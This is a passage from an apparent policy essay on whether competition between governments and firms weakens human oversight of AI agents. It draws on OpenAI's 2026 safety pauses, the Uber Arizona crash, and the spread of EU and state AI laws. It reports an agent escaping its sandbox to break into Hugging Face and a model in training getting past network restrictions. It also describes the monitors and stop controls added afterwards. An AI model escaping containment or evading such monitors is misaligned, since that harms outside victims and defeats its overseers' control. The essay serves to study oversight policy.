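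In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, which included practices that go beyond what the law requires. A competitor clause can loosen those voluntary practices most easily, since a rival's conduct doesn't excuse a company from a legal duty. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version could keep, narrow or drop the clause.

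There is some evidence that speed had already affected OpenAI's checks. The Decoder noted in 2025 that the framework followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the framework, OpenAI says that more frequent releases require evaluations that can run at scale, with deeper reviews from time to time. Competition may explain the faster schedule, but so may the better training methods that OpenAI mentions, and automated tests aren't necessarily worse than slow ones.

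### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI also slowed itself down in 2026, which a simple race model would not predict. In August an upcoming model, Astra, performed well enough in OpenAI's tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that it also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would be unable to proceed with their work until the requirements were met.

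On 20 September a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November the company confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and admitted that its new requirements slow releases. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that it takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to the Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

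These costs are real, and OpenAI said it accepted them because of its own security requirements. That is evidence against the view that competition leaves a developer no choice, but weaker evidence against the milder view that competition lowers standards unless something counteracts it. The pauses came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when lawmakers, customers and the press were watching. A company learns from such an accident how much of the damage it will bear itself, and in the two-vendor example a vendor keeps its checks once its own loss exceeds the savings from dropping them plus the sales at stake. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, since an agent that escapes its sandbox threatens the company's own systems first.

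A pause can be compatible with a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows all teams' capabilities, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second team. A leader with a comfortable margin can therefore pause for two weeks. A long pause with a rival close behind would be a stronger test, but applying it would require knowing how large OpenAI thought its lead was.

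### Evidence on human supervision

The evidence on safety in general consists of a handful of theoretical models, one experiment with ambiguous results, a survey of expert opinion, a clause in one company's rules and a series of pauses. Very little of it measures whether people can see, judge and stop what an agent does. The theoretical models treat safety as a single quantity, and the experiment represented it with a button. OpenAI's framework sets its thresholds by what an AI model can do, and the safeguards it requires need not involve a person.

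The pauses are a partial exception, because OpenAI changed its supervision of agents along with its training schedule. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes automated monitors that examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and alert human responders when they may need to intervene. In the September incident, the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own figures, and an attack is easier to catch once it has been studied. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can now cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop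 order.

OpenAI therefore changed its supervision in two directions in the same year. It took people out of most routine approvals for Codex, its coding agent. For its own research, it put people on call to back up automated monitors and made it easier for them to stop a run. The first change makes a product faster for customers, who can switch to a rival, while the second followed incidents that had embarrassed the company. This roughly fits the idea that competition affects the checks customers notice and accidents affect the rest, but two changes at one company are thin evidence for a pattern.

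The closest thing to a race over human supervision may be the spread of automated approval, which OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted for their coding agents in 2026. The companies may have copied each other to keep customers, or each may have found that tired users approve almost everything. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives some support to the second explanation. Each company's internal discussions of the change would help distinguish the two explanations. Both companies have published their safety reasons, but neither has much reason to publish commercial ones.

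## The Delaware effect, or competing with lax rules

The Delaware effect occurs when governments loosen their rules because firms can choose which jurisdiction's law governs them. It is named after the US state where many of the country's largest companies are incorporated.

### Company charters

A US company gets its legal existence from a state charter. The founders can pick any state, even one where the company has no office or customers, and the company can later move its charter to another state. Courts apply the chosen state's law to disputes between directors and shareholders, such as whether directors may fight off a takeover bid that most shareholders want to accept. The charter affects little else, so a company with a Delaware charter and a factory in Ohio must still follow Ohio's pollution rules.

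This is an origin rule, because the company stays subject to the law of the place it comes from, wherever it operates. Under a destination rule, the law of the place where people buy or use a product applies, so a toy maker in Vietnam that sells in France has to meet the EU's safety standards.

States collect fees from the companies they charter. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued in the Yale Law Journal that competition for these charters had corrupted company law. Managers decide where a company incorporates, and they like rules that shield them from lawsuits and takeovers. A state that wants their business writes such rules and other states follow, which harms shareholders. Cary called this a "race for the bottom".

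Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by lax law. If a law lets managers divert 5 of every 100 units of a company's value, investors who foresee this will pay only 95 for the shares. The founders lose the 5 themselves, so they have a reason to choose a stricter state. Ahdieh (2012) summarises the reply as a race to the top, in which competition gives shareholders the law they want.

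Cary and Winter disagreed about whether investors understand the law well enough to reflect it in the share price, and whether managers suffer when that price falls. Winter's case is strongest when a company first sells its shares. Managers who move the charter years later have already raised the money, and a lower share price hurts them only through their own holdings, the cost of new capital and the threat of a takeover.

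The states may also compete less than either side assumed. In the early 2000s about half of listed companies were incorporated in states other than Delaware, but most of these had stayed in the state of their headquarters, and no other state was a serious rival for companies that shopped around. Freedom to choose a jurisdiction is evidently not enough to start a race, since, as the Yale law professor Roberta Romano notes, other federal systems of company law exist and none has an equivalent of Delaware.

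Winter's reply is also less reassuring for AI agents than for shares. An investor who distrusts Delaware's law can refuse to buy shares or pay less for them. People whose records leak because someone else's agent ran unsupervised were not paying for that agent, so they could not respond in the same way.

### What happens when states can't compete on one rule

Richard Revesz, the legal scholar who defended competition between states over pollution rules, also argued in 1992 that if states are racing to the bottom, a federal minimum on one subject will shift the race to other rules or to taxes. This argument applies even if his defense of competition was wrong.

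Suppose a factory owner looks only at the total cost of each location, and two rival states have bid each other down to 4 for cleaning the factory's smoke and 3 in taxes. If Congress then requires every factory to spend 6 on cleaning, the total rises to 9 in both states, and they compete again by cutting taxes until it is back to 7. The air is cleaner, but the tax is now only 1, so the schools lose two-thirds of what the factory paid them. To stop the race altogether, Congress would have to fix taxes and everything else a state can offer.

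How damaging this is depends on what the states give up instead. If a minimum for oversight of AI agents led a state to offer tax breaks, people outside the state would still be protected, and voters could see the cost in the budget. If the state stopped inspecting, the minimum would protect nobody. Revesz's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a minimum makes everyone better off, but a weaker reason to think it fails to protect the people it covers.

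Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, also separates the race to the bottom from another justification for federal rules, that pollution crosses borders. A state can keep its own air clean by encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near the border, so that the wind carries the smoke to its neighbours. This harms the neighbours even if no state has lowered its standards to attract factories. AI agents raise the same problem, because an agent running in one state can damage a company in another whether or not the two states compete.

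### Four conditions, applied to AI agents

The Delaware effect is most likely to do harm when firms can move cheaply, the origin rule applies, the state gains revenue or jobs, and the harm falls outside the state. Company charters come close to meeting all four conditions. Moving a charter takes paperwork and a shareholder vote, the new state's corporate law then applies, the state collects fees with little effort, and most shareholders live in other states.

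A developer of AI agents can move its charter as easily as any other company, but doing so doesn't change its duties to users or outsiders. Moving its engineers is expensive, since they have homes and families and can quit. Moving the computing is easier, because an agent can run on servers in another state while its developers stay where they are. A law that depended on where the servers are would therefore be easier to avoid than one that applied to the people in charge of the agent.

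The condition that agents most often fail is the origin rule, under which the law of the developer's home applies wherever the agent is used. Suppose a developer in Texas sells an agent to a company in California, and California regulates how companies there use agents. The developer's location then matters little, and the developer gains nothing by moving to Nevada.

Complaints from people who want lighter rules fit this picture. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Adam Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, asked Congress to override state laws on advanced AI models. He objected that one or two large states were in effect imposing their standard on the whole country. If each developer were bound only by its home state's law, a developer that disliked California's rules could leave, and Congress would not need to step in.

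An agent that a developer tests on its own servers has no user whose state could regulate it. In practice, the main law that applies before anything goes wrong is that of the developer's location. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in such a test. A government that wanted to host this work could offer light rules, gain the taxes and salaries, and bear little of the damage, since an escaped agent's victims can be anywhere on the internet. The Delaware effect on human oversight therefore seems most plausible in internal testing.

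### Uber's move to Arizona

Something similar has already happened with self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber began testing them in San Francisco without the permit that California required and that 20 other companies held. Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars, each with a safety driver, did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle (Fortune, 2016). The state's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of all 16 cars and invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber declined and shipped the cars to Arizona. The state's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted the company on social media, according to KPBS's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California To Arizona* (2016). Ducey said the matter was about economic development and added, "California may not want you, but we do."

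In Arizona, Ducey's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply before testing.

The fullest account of what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's cars at first carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other watched a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for the driver to do.

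On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at 45 mph in Tempe when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point and rely on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian, who died at the scene.

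The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that removing the second person had made the remaining operator's task harder and taken away a safeguard. Uber had a camera pointed at every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. The reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The investigators also regarded long lapses of attention as typical when people monitor a machine that usually works. Programmers who approve one harmless command after another develop a similar fatigue.

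The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing, but the state's lax rules explain less of the crash than the order of events suggests. Uber cut the second operator about ten months after the move, and the California permit conditions that the NTSB lists do not require one. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance on second operators before the crash. Uber's stated reason for the cut, to put more cars on the road, is better explained by pressure to develop the technology quickly than by a bargain with a state.

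A permit might have helped indirectly. California required companies to train their operators, test in controlled conditions first and report crashes. Arizona's officials told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but an official who had read the reports could have asked why they happened.

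Uber's cars were subject to the law of whichever state they drove in, which is a destination rule. Uber could still escape California's rules because a test car can use any suitable road, whereas a taxi service has to go where its passengers are. A destination rule therefore restrains a company only once it needs that market, and a company that is still testing may not need any particular market.

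The harm occurred in Arizona, the same state that had invited the cars and gained the jobs, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe. Revesz might say the state was entitled to trade risk for wages. But Swire's objection applies, because a state that collects no safety data can't know how much risk it is accepting.

The crash did more than any statute to bring a second person back to test cars. Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. Pennsylvania, in its new guidance, asked for a second operator or extra training only above that speed. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but in November 2019 it still allowed other companies to test as Uber had before the crash.

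### Driverless cars since the crash

Arizona's openness later looked much better. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a public taxi service without human drivers in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to California and later to Texas, which at that time also required no state permit. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's record in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found that Waymo had 68% fewer per mile. Waymo publishes its own, newer injury figures, which cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

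| City | State rules | Crashes compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Permissive | 76% fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Austin | Permissive | 4% more | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | Permit required | 35% fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | Permit required | 71% fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 |

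The odd result for Austin rests on a small sample, since Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. In the newer figures, Waymo's cars are in injury crashes about as rarely in the permissive cities as in the Californian ones, so lax rules did not make its driving worse. Waymo may use much the same procedures everywhere, in which case California's requirements could partly explain its record in Arizona.

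IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to report their mileage and Waymo volunteers it. A careless firm could therefore move to a permissive state and keep its crash rate unknown. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into even Waymo, over its cars passing school buses in Austin while children were getting on or off, and further incidents followed a recall in December 2025, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026).

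Waymo's taxis have no human driver, which is a larger cut in oversight than Uber's. Removing a human check can be efficient once the machine is good enough to do without it. Uber removed a human check while its system still could not anticipate people crossing outside a crosswalk, whom its operators reported encountering on the road. A state that wants to allow cuts like Waymo's and prevent cuts like Uber's has to know how well the systems perform, which requires at least some reporting.

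### Colorado, Utah and the EU

Governments loosened, dropped or delayed several AI rules in 2026. A race between jurisdictions is one explanation, but lawsuits, pressure from Washington and doubts about a rule can produce the same result. Three cases can show how easy it is to see a race where there may be none, but they can't settle how often governments race. Statistical studies of taxes, wages and pollution are better suited to that question.

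Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring, and only marginally at how staff supervise agents. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. By then the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had both sued over the original act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and no court had ruled.

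Lawsuits may explain the timing, but Colorado officials had doubts about the act earlier. By September 2025, as Thierer told Congress, Polis had asked for a federal law to override acts like Colorado's and had endorsed a moratorium on state AI rules, and lawmakers had delayed the act because of its costs and confusing provisions. Thierer wanted the act gone and chose quotations that supported his case, but the delay came before the Justice Department created its task force for challenging state AI laws.

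Polis complained that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, not that Colorado's employers would leave for Utah. He may also have feared losing employers, which a governor has little reason to admit. But he asked Congress to bind all states equally, which would have been an odd way to undercut the others.

The federal government did give states a financial reason to loosen their rules. The December 2025 executive order that created the task force also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. A state that repeals a law to keep this money gains revenue from lax rules, as Delaware does from charters, but the revenue comes from the federal government instead of firms. This incentive works even if no firm moves and no other state competes.

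Federal pressure is the leading explanation for the failure of HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors might use. It dealt with disclosure, not with who supervises an agent at work. A House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate.

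The letter may not have killed the bill, since many bills die without one. But the bill covered developers based on their size and the computing power they used, so it would have been hard to argue that the state would lose local firms. Fiefia won his party's primary for a Senate seat in June with 69.5% of the vote, which suggests that the bill did him little harm with Republican voters.

Rivalry between countries may still have played a part. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments strip away safety rules for fear that a rival nation will dominate AI, and that each country's deregulation leaves all of them more vulnerable. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress considered but did not enact, warned that without it the US would lose to China. On this account, the federal government pressured Utah because it believed the country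 was in a race, though Utah itself was not competing with anyone. If so, a national minimum would stop states from competing with each other but would not end the competition between countries.

The EU's decision bears most directly on human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission, which had proposed the delay, said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This reason concerns the timetable more than the duties themselves, and it is plausible, since a company can hardly show that it meets an unfinished standard.

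European officials were also concerned about competition. Abiri points to the Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and to American pressure on allies to loosen their rules. This is evidence of the mood in which the EU acted, but it doesn't explain why the EU chose those dates. The act follows a destination rule, so an American developer that sells in Europe gains as much from the delay as a European one. The delay therefore makes little sense as a bid to get developers to move to Europe. It makes more sense as a bid to keep them selling there, and to spare European companies the cost of overseeing the systems they use while their competitors abroad have no such duty.

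## The California effect, or strict rules that spread

A destination rule can also raise standards outside the territory where it applies. A company that must meet a strict rule to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to meet that rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. David Vogel of the University of California, Berkeley, called this the California effect. His book *Trading up* (1995) challenged the common belief that international trade weakens consumer and environmental protection.

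### California's car rules

Vogel considers car emissions the prime example, according to Ma and Woods's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* (2022). A carmaker has to use cleaner engines to sell cars in California. Designing an engine is expensive but building more copies is cheap, so the company may put the same engine in the cars it sells elsewhere. It then has a reason to want other governments to adopt California's rule, because competitors that don't sell in California can still make cheaper, dirtier cars.

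*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how California's car emissions rules spread. California set the first US limits in the early 1960s, as smog over Los Angeles got worse. The car industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits a few years later, the industry began asking for a national standard. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965. In 1967, with carmakers willing to accept two standards but not more, it overrode state rules and allowed only California to seek a waiver.

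This history supports only part of Vogel's mechanism. California's rule did push other governments to act, but carmakers could evidently build to two standards when they had to. Scholars still disagree about cars. Some argue that they cost so much to develop that making one version for the world makes sense, while others point out that manufacturers fit different technology to meet different national limits.

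The effect also seems weaker outside the car industry. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what it cost to reduce pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One likely reason is that much of this spending goes on factories, and cleaning up a factory in Ohio doesn't help its owner sell anything in California. Rules about a product, such as a requirement for approval prompts in AI agents, should therefore spread more easily than rules about how a company makes it, such as how a developer supervises agents during its own tests.

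### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended Vogel's idea from American states to the world. She calls the EU's version the Brussels effect. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she argues that market forces make one government's rules global only if five conditions hold.

For its strict rules to spread, a government must control a market too valuable for firms to leave. The market's value to a firm depends on how much the firm sells there. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted. The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. Its rules must also be the strictest, since a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the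 others as well.

The fourth condition is that the regulated party can't move away. If the EU taxed financial trades, traders could go to another financial centre. European consumers stay in Europe, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to follow European rules. The Delaware effect, by contrast, depends on companies being able to move their charters.

The fifth condition is that the firm can't easily divide its product or conduct between markets, or that dividing it costs more than it saves. Sometimes the law makes division impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in only one place. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe. Most often the obstacle is cost. Dow Chemical,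 for example, announced that all its production would comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it was sold. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this last condition is the most useful analytically, because it explains why the same firm follows one rule worldwide and exploits lax versions of another.

Bradford distinguishes the *de facto* effect, in which firms apply the strict rule everywhere while the law elsewhere stays the same, from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments write the rule into their own law. The difference matters for AI agents because a developer that voluntarily follows a strict European practice in Texas can drop it there as soon as a rival gains customers by doing without it. Only a copied law would also bind that rival, which may never have sold anything in Europe.

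Several of Bradford's conditions may not hold for human oversight. The EU's market is large enough, but its capacity to regulate is in doubt. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards weren't ready. Those duties may also cover few agents. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and an ordinary coding agent is probably not among them. The condition that the regulated activity can't move elsewhere fails for agents that a developer only tests on its own servers. For agents that people do buy, the spread of EU rules depends mostly on whether the developer can use different oversight in different places.

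### Which parts of oversight could spread

In their analysis of the draft AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung asked how early in production a company would have to split an AI system into two versions. A second version means a second model if a rule affects the training data, but may need only a setting if the rule affects just what users see on the screen. After Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to cut back Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can usually tell which customers are in the EU from their internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore list human oversight among the requirements that firms might meet through shallow changes only in the EU.

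Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a million customers outside the strict market. Training its agent to be more cautious makes it slightly less useful, which costs the developer 2 for each of those customers, or 2 million in total. Training and maintaining a second, less cautious model would cost 30 million, so everyone gets the cautious one. Mandatory approval prompts annoy customers more and would cost the developer 20 each in lost sales, or 20 million. But switching the prompts off by location costs only 100,000, so customers elsewhere never see them. The developer would leave them on everywhere only if it had fewer than 5,000 customers outside the strict market.

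Companies can just as easily staff each market differently. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company designs the overseers' screens once but has to hire more overseers as use grows, much as Facebook has needed thousands of content moderators. Bradford counts labour rules among those that rarely spread, because a firm can pay Europe's minimum wage in Europe and a lower one elsewhere. A bank that needs a trained reviewer for its agents in Paris doesn't have to hire one for its agents in Dallas.

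A company-wide process is harder to divide by market. One estimate for the European Commission put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain, and a second, laxer system would save little. Siegmann and Anderljung think companies will often apply a new risk management system worldwide. They add that a fault found in Europe may force repairs elsewhere, since an American court could ask why the company ignored a known risk. But that legal risk could also lead a company to keep its European product separate, so that a fault there implies nothing about its other products.

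| Part of oversight | What a laxer version elsewhere would take | Could it spread through firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Training an agent to stop when told | A second model, unless later adjustments can undo the training | Probably |
| Company-wide incident process | A second set of procedures | Probably |
| Activity logs and stop controls | Removing or hiding something the company has already built | Probably |
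| Approval prompts | A setting tied to the user's location | Only if customers want them |
| Trained reviewers and people on call | Hiring fewer people elsewhere | Unlikely |

The entry on training is the least certain. The draft AI Act said that overseers must be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that a developer could have to retrain the system so that people can interpret its output. If the developer can instead comply by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) or by filtering the output, a separate version becomes much cheaper. A developer may even be able to change how often an agent asks for permission by rewriting its instructions.

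Approval prompts could still spread if customers demanded them. Bradford notes that some firms keep one high standard everywhere to help their reputation and to avoid signaling that they care less about customers outside Europe. Firms seem less likely to do this for prompts, since users of Claude Code approve nearly all of them and often switch them off.

Oversight tools could therefore spread further than their use. A developer that builds a stop button for Europeans will probably include it for Texans too, but nobody in Texas is required to watch the agent for problems.

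### Agents that reached Europe late

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI repeatedly released agent features elsewhere before offering them in Europe. Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to book tickets or order shopping, launched in the United States in January 2025. On 21 February OpenAI extended it to countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK, but not to the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein or Iceland, according to *OpenAI rolls out its AI agent, Operator, in several countries* (2025).

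OpenAI's coding agent followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced on 16 April that Codex could now operate a user's computer. *OpenAI Launches Codex for (Almost) Everything* (2026), from the small news site Doolpa, reported that the feature was unavailable in Europe, the UK and Switzerland at launch. It arrived there on 16 June, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI in Europe* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) listed a feature that turns a task the user demonstrates into a skill the agent can reuse. It too was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland.

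OpenAI said little publicly about the reason for the first delay. The Decoder reported only that the company was still working on making Operator available in the missing countries. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* blamed regulatory hurdles, but that was the outlet's own interpretation. The AI Act can't be the whole reason, since Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU. Privacy law is a more plausible explanation, because all these countries have broadly similar data protection rules and an agent that watches a user's screen sees a lot of personal data. But the UK had such rules when it got Operator in February 2025, along with Japan and Brazil. Translation, testing or a shortage of staff could also have played a part.

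The two-month delays are consistent with Bradford's claim that firms rarely abandon the European market, but they fit a warning by Siegmann and Anderljung better. A company may develop a product for customers elsewhere first and meet Europe's requirements only when it is ready to expand, which weakens the Brussels effect. During those months, the rest of the world uses a version that the company designed without Europe's requirements in mind.

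Codex's "memories" feature, which lets the agent remember a user's preferences and working habits, reached Europe along with the agent's other new abilities. It is off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *Now in Europe*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. The company could also set the default for approval prompts by region. Customers can already keep an agent's data traffic inside the EU, and Vaughan writes that the tools for this have matured considerably. Such tools make it easier to run a separate European service with separate rules.

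These cases, all from one company, show that a developer can offer different versions of an agent in different places, but not how many developers do. None involves a rule on human oversight, so they are indirect evidence of how firms would respond to one.

### From California to New York and Illinois

The spread of state laws on the most advanced AI models is an example of governments adopting similar rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a guide from the American centrist group Center Forward, the law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who blow the whistle.

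Part of SB 53 reaches the whole country without any other state copying it. People in Ohio can read a risk assessment that a company publishes for Californians, and the company could hardly prevent that. Publication is perhaps the legal duty that is hardest to confine to one state. The whistleblower rules are closer to labour law, and a company could in principle treat its staff in other states differently.

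New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53 but goes further in places. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53, so New York did not simply copy California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to document their models' risks. According to Center Forward, the RAISE Act also requires them to send regulators an analysis of risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and critical infrastructure before they release a model or a major update.

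The New York bill that Fu and Phillips-Robins described in September 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Center Forward's summary of the law doesn't include this ban, so New York seems to have dropped the part of the bill that went furthest beyond disclosure.

It is less clear which state first added outside audits. Center Forward says that New York requires an independent audit every year, but according to other reports, Illinois was the first state to do so, with SB 315. Either way, the audits add to California's model, which relies more on developers' own disclosures.

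Colorado's broader AI Act did not spread in this way. It came out of a working group with members from several states, and similar bills followed elsewhere, but Virginia's governor vetoed one and Texas narrowed another until it mostly restated existing discrimination law. Colorado then replaced its own act. The most likely reason for the difference is the cost of compliance. A developer that has written a safety document for California can reuse most of it in New York, so a second law of this kind adds little expense and gives the developer less reason to oppose it. Low costs don't guarantee that a bill will pass, though. Utah's disclosure bill failed after the White House opposed it.

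The requirements that have spread so far mainly cover testing, disclosure and possibly audits. California's and New York's laws don't specify when an agent must stop for approval or how many people should watch it. The closest provision to a rule on human supervision is California's duty to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from system failures. Schmidt's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, a law student's commentary, interprets such failures to include a system operating without effective human oversight. Even on that reading, a company would report the failure afterwards and could still decide how much supervision is enough.

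### Rules made by other people's voters

The California effect is a problem for democracy because people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislature, yet its rules may determine which AI products they can buy. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York feel entitled "to impose their will on the rest of the country". By their count, these four states account for almost a quarter of more than 1,000 AI bills. Critics of the EU make the same complaint on behalf of poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that EU rules spread without democratic participation by the people they affect or regard for local conditions.

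According to Bradford, the EU usually answers that it coerces nobody and only asks foreign companies to follow its rules when they sell in Europe. She argues that the global effect is largely an unintended result of the EU's efforts to build a single market. These points answer the charge of imperialism better than they answer the complaint that people outside the EU have no vote on its rules. A company may freely choose to sell one version everywhere, but its customers in Ohio or Kenya didn't make that choice.

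Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that Congress can step in when one state goes too far, and that it has done so quickly. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a far weaker standard. But they think stepping in makes sense only if the state's rule is an outlier, has real flaws and is likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they found no state AI law that met all three conditions.

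Lax rules can also affect people who had no vote on them. If Texas lets a company run its agents unsupervised and one of them breaks into a Californian hospital's records, the patients had no vote in Texas. Whichever state sets the standard, it will affect some people who can't vote there. This weakens the idea that letting each state set its own rules would respect everyone's vote, though it doesn't show that California's rule is the right one.

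The objection is strongest for rules that are hardest to apply in only one state. If California required a particular kind of training, people in Ohio would probably get the resulting model whether they liked it or not. If it required approval prompts, a developer could switch them off in Ohio, and Ohio's voters would have little to complain about. But they would also get no protection unless their own legislature passed such a rule.

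## How often governments have raced in other fields

Governments loosen their rules to compete for firms less often than the theory predicts. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. In their account, a race requires that firms move across borders because regulation suits them better elsewhere, and that governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions are rarely met.

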